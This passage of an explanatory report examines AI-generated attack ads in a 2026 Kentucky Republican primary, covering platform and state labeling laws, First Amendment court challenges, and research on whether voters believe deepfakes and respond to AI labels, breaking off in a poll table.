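The major platforms have their own labeling rules. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among those that require disclosures. Google, which owns YouTube, began requiring election advertisers in November 2023 to disclose realistic AI-generated depictions of people and events. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in January 2024 with a disclosure rule for political ads that realistically show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Meta said it would reject ads that broke the rule.

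These rules require sponsors to disclose that footage is artificial, but they don't require it to be truthful. The hotel ad's label would probably have satisfied them. Kentucky 4th PAC could have had more trouble if it had bought space for the battlefield ad on these platforms without declaring the AI, but no report establishes whether it did. The rules also cover only paid advertising, and much of the hotel ad's fame came from news coverage and from posts by people condemning it, including Greene.

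### What Congress has considered

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act is the bill that comes closest to covering the Kentucky ads. It would ban the knowing use of deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The 2023 version applied to "any person", as Cooksey noted, which would include super PACs. It would have closed the main gap in the fraudulent misrepresentation law by applying to outside groups and by covering lies about a candidate as well as impersonation.

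The sponsors also wanted to let candidates sue in federal court to have a deepfake taken down and to seek damages, but they exempted satire and parody. MAGA KY would certainly have claimed that exemption, and a judge would have had to decide within days whether the hotel ad qualified. Kentucky 4th PAC had not called its ad satire, but it could have claimed the exemption too.

Another bill from 2023, the REAL Political Advertisements Act, would have required labels on AI-generated content in political ads and left the details to the FEC. A third, the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act, dealt with AI imitations of a candidate's voice, so it would probably not have applied to two ads in which a narrator speaks all the quoted lines. None of the three passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

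Members of both parties reintroduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in 2025. Gerbo found in late May 2026, a week after Massie's defeat, that the bill was in House and Senate committees and neither had acted on it. No progress has been reported since. Supporters of the Take It Down Act are also pressing for the Defiance Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. Like the existing law, it would not have covered the hotel ad.

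Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Before the midterms, Axios reported that Democrats wanted to require AI disclosures if they won control of Congress. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his advisers ran the group that made the hotel ad.

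## Could a state forbid such ads, or require labels, under the First Amendment?

A state probably could not forbid ads like the two in Kentucky. It is unsettled whether a state could require their sponsors to add an AI label. Since August 2025, federal judges have ruled against deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, even though Montana's law allowed any deepfake that carried a label. Those trial-court rulings do not bind courts in Kentucky, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the subject.

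### Two kinds of state law

In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. Twenty-eight required a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even if they were labeled, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026).

A label law may do little to restrain an ad. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, released an AI-generated video in which he drove a tractor toward the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, as she lay on the ground. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) reported that the video ended with an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general reciting the notice that Michigan requires. Nesbitt used the required notice as another joke.

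Label laws also differ in which races they cover. Louisiana's, passed the same month, excludes candidates for federal office, so a law like it would not have helped Massie or Gallrein.

The prohibitions carry heavier penalties. In Minnesota, repeat offenders can get up to five years in prison, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the law has no exemption for parody or satire. Maryland's 2026 law also allows up to five years, but prosecutors have to prove more. They must show that the offender knowingly or recklessly used the deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a vote. They must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, though the law does not define that harm. In Maryland, MAGA KY's label would not by itself have protected the hotel ad, but a prosecutor would have had to prove more than that the ad misled people about Massie.

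### How judges test these laws

The First Amendment protects much false political speech. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that the Supreme Court allows restrictions on content only in a few traditional categories, including defamation and fraud. These categories usually require proof of actual harm, but most deepfake laws do not.

A law outside those categories that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. This test would apply to a ban on lies about candidates but not to a limit on the volume of campaign loudspeakers.

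Judges are especially suspicious of viewpoint discrimination, which means favoring one opinion on a subject over another. An example would be a law that let a super PAC fake a video of Gallrein winning a battle but not one of him running away.

A mandatory AI label raises a separate problem, compelled speech, even when the sponsor can still run the ad. The government generally cannot force people to express a message they disagree with, for instance by ordering a cartoonist to print "this never happened" under a drawing.

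### The Montana case

The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) bars campaigns and political committees from paying for a deepfake of a candidate during the 60 days before voting starts unless it carries a notice. The law covers AI-generated depictions made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, or to otherwise deceive a voter. The notice must state that AI has significantly edited the material and that it "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In a video, the notice must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4% of the picture's height.

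The law lets a candidate sue to stop the ad and collect damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The state's Commissioner of Political Practices can investigate complaints, and a third violation can lead to two years in prison. The law exempts satire and parody but does not define them.

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government, which mails voters criticism of legislators' records. Before the 2026 primary, it sent three mailers with AI-generated or AI-altered images and no AI label. Two added pride flags and pronoun pins to real photographs of Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, both Republican candidates, to criticize their votes on gender-related bills. The third criticized a vote to raise the gas tax. It showed a candidate holding a gas pump with dollar bills pouring from the nozzle and the price listed as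 "Arm" and "Leg", according to Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

The commissioner, Chris Gallus, received a complaint about each mailer. Bartel sued in May, arguing that the threat of prosecution was keeping him from sending similar mailers before the general election. On August 20, the day before the hearing, Gallus announced he would dismiss all three complaints because the mailers were satire and had never needed a label. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from the firm representing Bartel, called the timing "difficult to ignore".

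Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel on September 16. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the fullest public summary of her reasoning, she held that the promised dismissals did not end the dispute and that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint. She accepted that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest.

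In their *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Monforton and Schulman pointed out that the law allowed AI-generated content that improved a candidate's reputation, and that the attorney general had not tried to defend this distinction based on viewpoint.

Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order stops the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee. It does not protect anyone else. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy for people who have not sued. The order is also preliminary, based on her view that Bartel is likely to win, and the case continues.

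The bill's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended it by saying that it "just requires disclosure", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Many legislators elsewhere also relied on the distinction between requiring disclosure and banning deepfakes. In spring 2025, R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) noted that no federal court had blocked a disclosure law, and predicted that a narrow one would do better than a ban. Montana's law is an imperfect test of that prediction, because it applied mainly to hostile portrayals and allowed prison sentences for repeat offenders. But a state can no longer assume that allowing labeled deepfakes will keep a court from blocking its law.

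### California and Hawaii

Christopher Kohls, a YouTube satirist who calls himself "Mr. Reagan", brought the best-known challenge to such laws. In 2024 he posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI imitation of her voice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned the video and later signed deepfake laws, and Kohls sued.

One of them, AB 2839, prohibited materially deceptive content that was likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or chances. Any viewer could sue for damages, and satire was exempt only if it carried a label. California argued in court that the law restricted knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Judge John Mendez summarized that argument in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), then temporarily blocked the law.

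Mendez issued a permanent ruling against the law on August 29, 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, but held that the law was too vague and was not the least restrictive means of serving that interest. He also objected to the forced label on satire, writing that the government "may not dictate the canon of comedy", according to the Washington Times. News reports say he struck down the law, but Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) specifies that his order forbids enforcement against the plaintiffs.

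Earlier that month, Mendez had also thrown out AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner reported in *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* that he based that decision on websites' immunity under Section 230, so it has less bearing on the Kentucky ads.

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the satirical website The Babylon Bee in its challenge to a Hawaii law. The law prohibited distributing deceptive media in "reckless disregard" of the risk to a candidate's reputation or prospects, unless the media carried a label. Park found that a risk of harm fell short of what defamation or fraud requires, and that the state had less restrictive options, such as teaching people to recognize fakes.

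### Minnesota

Minnesota's ban is still in force, but no appeals court has upheld it. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared his work online, challenged the ban in court. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the law while their lawsuit continues.

The court did not reach the First Amendment question. It found that Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, which put them outside Minnesota's statute. Franson could sue because she had reposted his work without a label, but she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quoted Chief Judge Steven Colloton as saying the delay undercut her "sense of urgency".

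The social media company X has brought its own lawsuit against the Minnesota law, arguing that the law interferes with a platform's right to decide what to publish (aiforlawyers, *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*). No decision in that case is known.

### How good is the states' case?

The states have won part of the argument, since every judge who reached the question agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest. The Montana Legislature warned in the preamble to its law that a fabricated scene may "irreparably" taint a voter's opinion of a candidate. Voters can hardly weigh an accusation if they are mistaken about whether the footage is real.

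States can also argue that a label is a very small burden, because the sponsor can still run the ad, make the accusation and use the pictures. Montana compared its notice to the "paid for by" disclosures that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Judges review such rules under exacting scrutiny, a more lenient standard that requires a substantial connection to an important government interest. If courts treat AI labels the same way, a state has a good chance of winning.

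Monforton and Schulman answered that a notice of who paid for an ad helps voters trace campaign money, whereas Montana's notice is a comment on the ad itself. Bartel would have had to label his own mailer, which told voters that a senator had raised the gas tax, as showing something false. This is a strong objection to Montana's wording but a much weaker one to a notice like MAGA KY's, which disclosed that AI had created the ad without conceding that the accusation was untrue.

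Opponents of such laws usually prefer counter-speech, which means answering false speech with true speech. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a law review article, gives the example of a doctored video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, which The Washington Post and others debunked. Massie likewise denounced the hotel ad as soon as reporters asked him about it. But people who saw the ad on television did not necessarily see his response, while a label would reach every viewer who noticed it. The availability of counter-speech is therefore a better argument against a ban than against a label, which also adds information.

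Montana's attorney general argued that the law was not vague because reasonable people would usually be able to tell whether something was a deepfake. That argument helps the law's opponents, because if people can usually tell, they have less need for a label.

Opponents add that states can enforce laws that do not single out AI. Montana cited the 2024 robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary. Bartel's lawyers replied that New Hampshire had charged the political consultant responsible with voter suppression. A jury acquitted him in 2025, so the example does not show that older laws are enough. Voter-suppression laws also would not have applied to the Kentucky ads, since neither ad misled anyone about how or when to vote.

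The most persuasive objection concerns satire. Montana had exempted it, and Bartel's mailers were obviously satirical, yet the complaints against him were pending for about four months before the commissioner decided that the mailers were jokes. People who cannot afford a lawsuit may choose not to publish satire. But if a state exempts satire more broadly, MAGA KY could label a realistic video of an affair "satirical" and claim the exemption.

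The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, warned that label laws also make officials decide what is true in a campaign. This concern is serious when a dispute is about a candidate's record. But nobody disputes that the scenes in the Kentucky ads were invented, so a judge could have ruled on whether the footage was real without deciding which man had betrayed Trump.

### How would Kentucky's law fare?

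No court is known to have ruled on whether KRS 117.322, Kentucky's labeling law, is constitutional, so this is a prediction based on cases elsewhere. It also assumes that the law covers the ad, which is doubtful for ads by super PACs and ads in congressional races.

| | Montana | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Candidates, parties, the commissioner and prosecutors | The candidate shown in the ad |
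| What the law covers | Deepfakes meant to injure a reputation or deceive voters | Realistic AI alterations made without the candidate's consent |
| Main consequences | Court orders, damages, fines and possible prison | A court order to add a label |
| Satire | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Independent groups | Bartel's committee faced three complaints | Mostly exempt |

Kentucky's law is easier to defend because its remedy is much milder. It also does not require an intent to injure anyone's reputation, so its text treats flattering and hostile deepfakes alike. An ad's sponsor would reply that in practice the law applies only to hostile ones, because candidates consent to flattering videos, or at least do not sue over them.

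The missing satire exemption is a bigger weakness. A satirist whose video is realistic enough to count as synthetic media might have to label it, and Mendez objected to such a requirement in California. Kentucky would argue that, under its law, the satirist at least would not be liable for damages.

The exception for independent expenditures could also hurt the state's case. It means the law restricts less speech, but it exempts the groups most likely to make deepfakes, as both Kentucky ads showed. A judge could reasonably question how much Kentucky cares about deceived voters if its law requires candidates but not super PACs to label deepfakes.

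The outcome would probably depend on which test the judge chose. Under strict scrutiny, Kentucky would be more likely to lose, because a judge who followed Watters and Mendez could nearly always point to counter-speech as a less restrictive alternative. If the judge treated the label as a disclosure like those in *Citizens United*, Kentucky would have the stronger argument, especially if the law required only a short, neutral notice such as MAGA KY's.

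Federal judges in Kentucky would also have to follow *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), in which the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. The court criticized Ohio for letting people file frivolous complaints and for not guaranteeing a decision before the election. Kentucky's law doesn't guarantee one either, but the loser may have to pay the winner's legal costs, which should discourage some weak claims. The state could also argue that requiring a label is far milder than punishing a lie.

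Because candidates enforce the law, a super PAC would have trouble finding an official to sue in advance, the way Bartel did in Montana. It would more likely raise the First Amendment as a defense after a candidate sued it in state circuit court, perhaps only days before the vote. Gallrein's claim over the apparently unlabeled battlefield ad would have been a fairly favorable case for the state. Massie would have been asking for a larger label, and it is harder to argue that the Constitution lets a court set the size of the lettering on an ad its sponsor calls a joke.

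## Do voters believe such ads, and do AI labels help?

Some viewers probably believed the hotel scene. Massie claimed that older voters were the most likely to believe it, but research on deepfakes gives that claim only mixed support. The scene could also have hurt him among viewers who didn't believe it. In several experiments, people judged a person more harshly after watching a video they knew was fake. Labels and warnings weaken this effect but don't remove it, and many viewers miss a label in small type.

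All of this evidence comes from other videos. No study of either Kentucky ad is known to exist.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Massie was worried about belief, but an ad like this can affect viewers in other ways, and researchers measure each effect separately:

- Belief: viewers think the event happened.
- Reputation: viewers think worse of the target, whether or not they believe the event happened.
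- Memory and sharing: viewers remember the story later or pass it on.
- Distrust: viewers become less willing to believe genuine video.

A person can recognize a fake and still share it, or forget the story but keep a vague dislike of the candidate. An experiment on one of these effects therefore can't show whether an ad has the others.

### How many people believe a fake scandal?

In one large American experiment, a little over 40% of participants believed such ads. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made their own deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. In fall 2020 they tested them on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people, who scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented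 as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others had a conventional attack ad or no fake.

The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Those differences are too small to be meaningful. On this evidence, a leaflet claiming that Massie was dating two members of the Squad might have fooled about as many people as the AI ad did. But AI video has improved a great deal since 2020, so realistic footage may now be more deceptive than audio or text.

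The same participants then watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the fakes. They did best when the event was sensational. 89% identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation before the election, but only 21% spotted a short fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan.

If the same pattern held in Kentucky, many viewers would have had reason to doubt the hotel ad's outrageous story and the foxhole scene in the ad against Gallrein. The ad against Gallrein was less famous, but its scene of him hurrying away from a Trump rally may have been the most believable fake in either ad, because it was much more ordinary and Gallrein was new to most voters, who had little to compare it with.

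### Are older viewers easier to fool?

Massie was right that many older people know little about the technology. *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the company iProov in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. The problem extends beyond older people. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times, nearly six in ten Americans were unsure what a deepfake was.

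Washburn's team, which includes Natalie Ebner, also provides the most direct support for Massie's claim. The researchers showed 40 photographs of real faces and 40 AI-generated faces to 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 adults aged 60 to 89. Participants saw each face for three seconds and rated how real it looked, from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). Both groups gave the real faces an average of about 0.2, while the fake faces averaged 0.43 in the younger group and 1.28 in the older group. Both groups therefore found the fakes more convincing than the real photographs, and the gap was over four times as large among older participants.

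This result is consistent with what Ebner told The Washington Times about deepfakes. But her participants judged still pictures of strangers against a gray background. Viewers of the hotel ad saw video of well-known politicians in an unlikely story, with a narrator explaining it.

Didem Pehlivanoglu, the other Florida researcher the newspaper interviewed, has also studied deepfake detection. In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues tested 2,203 undergraduates, whose average age was under 20, on images of faces. In *Fake News Detection in Aging During the Era of Infodemic* (2021), Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues compared young adults with people aged 61 to 87, but they used written news articles. Neither experiment shows how well older people recognize a fake video.

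Studies that used video had mixed results on whether older people are worse at detecting deepfakes. Barari and colleagues found that people aged 65 and over detected them as well as younger people did, but in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, older adults were somewhat less likely to identify a deepfake video correctly.

Washburn and colleagues acknowledge that video studies have found no consistent relationship with age. They add that most of those studies were not designed to compare age groups and that some included few older people. The Washington Times suggested that older viewers might especially trust an ad on a familiar television network. That is plausible, but none of these age comparisons tested it.

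Perhaps more relevantly, Barari and colleagues also found that people aged 65 and over detected fakes as well as everyone else but reacted to them more strongly. Massie could therefore have been right that the AI videos worked on older voters but wrong about why.

### Why older people share more false stories

Older Americans spread more misinformation online than younger ones. According to research from Princeton and New York University that Gerbo cited, people aged 65 and over shared about seven times as much false information on Facebook during the 2016 campaign as people aged 18 to 29. That doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't tell it was false.

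Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, tested that explanation against another, that older people are more partisan. They used signal detection theory, which separates discrimination, the ability to tell true stories from false ones, from bias, a general tendency to accept or share stories of a certain kind, such as those that flatter one's own party. Poor discrimination and strong bias can both lead to the same mistake. Someone with good discrimination and a strong bias will share true and false stories alike, as long as they help that person's party.

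In a study of nearly 2,500 adults in the United States and Brazil, participants aged 55 and over shared more misinformation than younger ones, and partisan bias explained the difference, according to CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025). The older participants were no worse at recognizing misinformation, but they were more inclined to believe and share whatever suited their party, true or false.

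Other research supports the first half of that conclusion. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies with 11,561 participants, found that older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones and more cautious about calling a headline true. Benjamin Lyons of the University of Utah analyzed survey experiments with about 10,000 people and concluded that older adults have more "congeniality bias", a preference for information that fits what they already think. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that older adults value accuracy but may end up "filtering truth through partisan identity". *Misinformation and the Aging American* (Lyons, 2026) rejects simple cognitive decline as the explanation.

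But the meta-analysis covered written headlines, and Ramos told The Washington Times that his study used written news. Judging a headline depends largely on the reader's knowledge of politics, which tends to increase with age. Judging a video also depends on noticing visual flaws, and age may not help with that.

Research on party loyalty is also hard to apply to a Republican primary, because both candidates belonged to the same party. Loyalty to Trump could have had a similar effect, though. An older Trump supporter might have shared the hotel ad online knowing it was fake, because it expressed what he thought of Massie, and a label would do little to stop him.

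There is less evidence on what people remember. In an Irish experiment, researchers invented damaging stories about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, and presented the stories as audio, text, or a video with a headline and text. They then asked participants whether they remembered the events. The deepfakes could fool people but may have been no more effective than plain text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. That fits the American results from 2020.

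### Can a fake do harm when viewers know it is fake?

Voters do believe such ads, at least for a while. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021. Some participants watched a genuine speech, and others watched a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the results.

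Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterward. Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the deepfakes, but didn't restore their opinion of the politicians. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand, since the others already had a low opinion.

Massie was vulnerable in this respect because most Republicans in his district had long liked him. The damage in the experiment had mostly faded by the end of the week, but participants saw the clip only once or twice and then heard no more about it. Among American participants, a second viewing increased the damage. MAGA KY released its ad about two weeks before the vote and could keep repeating it.

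The harm may also have little to do with AI. Barari and colleagues found that the fake video of Warren made people dislike her more, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of a conventional attack ad. MAGA KY might have had the same effect by putting Massie's photograph next to Ocasio-Cortez's, as it did in 2025.

#### What happens after an explicit warning?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people can disregard a video once they know it is fake. In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official appeared to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Before the deepfake, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and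 flagged as a deepfake video". In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out by noise.

The table gives the percentage in each group who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Group | Bribe, first experiment | Bribe, second experiment | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
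| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Confession drowned out | 12.0% | 10.4% | not tested |

In the second experiment, the warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), and the average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one, and −0.29 in the control group. The warned group's average was still 0.60 standard deviations above the control group's, which is usually considered a medium effect. In the first experiment, the difference was 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect.

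Some participants may have distrusted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. Of these, 54% in the first experiment and half in the third still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty.

These numbers are probably higher than they would be for a real politician. The official and the influencer existed only in the experiment, and participants knew almost nothing else about them. Some may have judged them like characters in a film, who can be guilty within a fictional story. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out. Kentucky Republicans had known Massie for more than a decade and had other evidence about him.

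A larger experiment produced a similar result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 British participants. Some watched a deepfake of a woman accusing a fictional local politician of a hit-and-run, while others read about the crash but saw no video. A warning again reduced the politician's perceived guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did. Among people who saw the video, the warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt scores. Clark and Lewandowsky also co-authored this paper, so it is a useful replication but not an independent one.

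AI labels may reduce voters' acceptance of an argument even less than their belief in a fake event. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans written messages about public policies, some labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed the labels, but the messages persuaded them equally well either way. That is reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Likewise, a voter who accepted the hotel ad's argument that Massie had betrayed Trump had no need to reject it on learning that AI had made the pictures.

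### Do deepfakes make people doubt real video?

Voters can believe such ads, and careless warnings can make this worse. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched four genuine videos and one deepfake. Those given no warning were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only genuine videos. When the researchers warned participants that at least one video was fake, only 21.6% picked out just the deepfake, and nearly half said more than one video was fake.

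Clark and Lewandowsky also tried a general warning, which asked participants to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Even when the video was real, the warning made participants less likely to think the official was guilty, by 0.60 standard deviations. The researchers recommend against such warnings. An accurate label on a particular ad is safer because it gives viewers no reason to doubt anything else.

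Partisanship affects this kind of distrust too. Barari and colleagues included a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president about a deal after the election. Half of the Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 20% of the Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to believe a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, by 81% to 58%. People were more skeptical when a clip made their own party look bad or the other party look good.

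Politicians can take advantage of this doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) explains that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". It also found that politicians could gain support by falsely calling a scandal fake, but that the tactic worked less well against video than against written reports. After two deepfakes in one race, a Kentucky candidate caught on a real video could more plausibly have called it fake.

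### Which labels work, and who pays for them?

Labels can hurt the candidate who runs an ad without helping the one it attacks. Scott Brennen and his colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy found this in 2024 in an online experiment with about 1,000 participants, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each participant saw two ads for fictional county commission candidates, either unlabeled or with one of two labels required by state law.

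Brennen described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). When an attack ad had no label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. A label lowered their opinion of the attacker, evidently because they disapproved of the use of AI, but didn't change their opinion of the target. The team had not predicted this result.

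The effects were small, partly because many participants never noticed the label. They appeared mostly when participants judged a candidate of their own party or one with no stated party. Participants already had such a low opinion of the other party's candidates that a label could hardly lower it further. Only registered Republicans could vote in the Kentucky primary, so these results suggest that a label would hurt a candidate somewhat more there than in a general election.

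#### Wording

Of the two labels Brennen tested, Michigan's warns that someone has "manipulated" the video by technical means and that the words or actions in it never took place. Florida's discloses that generative AI created the video "in whole or in part" but leaves open whether the events happened. Participants responded differently to the two. Those who saw Michigan's tended to assume that someone had used ordinary video editing, because the label doesn't mention AI. Brennen thought the word "manipulated" communicated a lot, but said researchers don't yet know the best wording.

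#### Size and timing

A foundation run by the American Association of Political Consultants tested AI labels of different sizes on a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, and participants recorded their reactions moment by moment. As soon as the label appeared, approval dropped sharply and attention rose, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Labels in larger type measurably reduced trust, while many viewers missed those in smaller type. People less familiar with technology were more likely to report a loss of trust.

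The label also reduced trust in a version of the ad that contained no AI. The association presents this as a warning to lawmakers, and its members would benefit from lighter rules. The result is still plausible, because viewers cannot check whether a label is accurate and may take it as a sign that something is wrong.

Advertisers have also tested how long a label should stay on screen, though only in ordinary commercials. In a test covered by Marketing Dive, 69% of viewers liked an ad with a text label throughout, and 70% liked it when the label appeared for only part of the time. With an icon instead, 56% liked the ad, compared with 63% when it had no disclosure. Showing the text label throughout rather than briefly therefore made almost no difference to how many viewers liked the ad. Voters may react differently to a continuous label on an attack ad, since they have more reason to resent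 being misled.

Clark and Lewandowsky, like Spearing's team, showed participants a separate warning before the video, with an explanation of what a deepfake is. Spearing's participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds. Political ads almost never come with such warnings, so these experiments are better evidence about strong warnings than about ordinary labels.

### What would this mean for the two Kentucky ads?

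The hotel ad's label was worded reasonably well but designed poorly. Like Florida's label, it mentioned AI, and the word "satirical" gave viewers a further hint that the events were invented. But it didn't plainly state that the dinner and hotel visit never happened. None of these experiments tested the word "satirical", which a viewer could take to mean that the ad was making fun of a real affair.

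The label's bigger weakness was its small type, which many viewers probably missed. Those who did read it were probably less likely to believe that the affair happened. Wang (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that AI labels made people rate content as less accurate but had limited effects beyond that, so these viewers could still have thought less of Massie after seeing the ad.

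The label may not have hurt MAGA KY much either. In Brennen's experiment, the attacker was a candidate, whom participants could rate lower. MAGA KY was not on the ballot, so viewers who disapproved of its methods could punish it only by turning against Gallrein. Some may have done so, since people on both sides blamed the opposing candidate for the ads, but others would have noticed that a separate group had paid for them.

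The ad against Gallrein had no apparent label, so Kentucky 4th PAC avoided even that risk. A label could have helped most with the rally scene, the more believable of the ad's two fabrications.

Labeling only one of the two ads could also have misled people. A Kentucky voter who noticed the label on the hotel ad might have assumed that the ad about Gallrein would have one too if its footage were fake.

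To measure how these ads affected voters, researchers would have had to test them on Republicans in the 4th district before the primary. They could have randomly assigned voters to see the hotel ad as it aired, the same ad with a larger label or no label, a conventional ad with the same script, or no ad. They would then have asked separate questions about whether voters believed the affair happened, what they thought of Massie and Gallrein, and whether they would share the video. They would have repeated the questions a week later. A similar test of the battlefield ad would have needed a version with a label added. Researchers could still run both experiments, but participants would now know who won, and many would already have read that the ads were fake.

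## Did the ads change the result?

The ads probably didn't change the result, although nobody has the evidence to rule it out. Gallrein won by almost ten percentage points, and researchers who test political ads rarely find effects large enough to reverse a margin like that. He gained in the polls while the ads were running, but so much else happened in those weeks that the polls can't show why.

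### How many votes would have had to change?

Gallrein received 57,822 votes (54.9%) and Massie 47,539 (45.1%), a margin of 10,283. Each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes, so Massie would have won if 5,142 of Gallrein's voters had chosen him instead. That is 4.9% of all voters, or about one in eleven of Gallrein's supporters. If only half of the voters saw the hotel ad, it would have had to change nearly one in ten of their votes to decide the race.

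An attack ad can also persuade people to stay at home. A Massie supporter who stays home reduces his total by one vote without adding one to Gallrein's, so the hotel ad would have had to keep more than 10,000 of them from voting to change the result.

For the two ads together to have decided the race, the hotel ad would have had to gain Gallrein over 5,000 votes, plus enough to replace any he lost because of the battlefield ad.

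An ad can decide a race without being the main reason for the outcome. Massie's share of the primary vote fell from 76% in 2024 to 45% in 2026, and one ad is very unlikely to explain most of that 31-point drop. But he could have lost 25 points for other reasons and still kept his seat, so the ad would have changed the result if it accounted for only the last five or so.

### What did the polls show?

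Two firms, Quantus Insights and Big Data Poll, surveyed likely primary voters in early April and again in May, after MAGA KY released the hotel ad.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Gallrein | Massie | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | April 6–7 | 438 | 38% | 47% | 14% |
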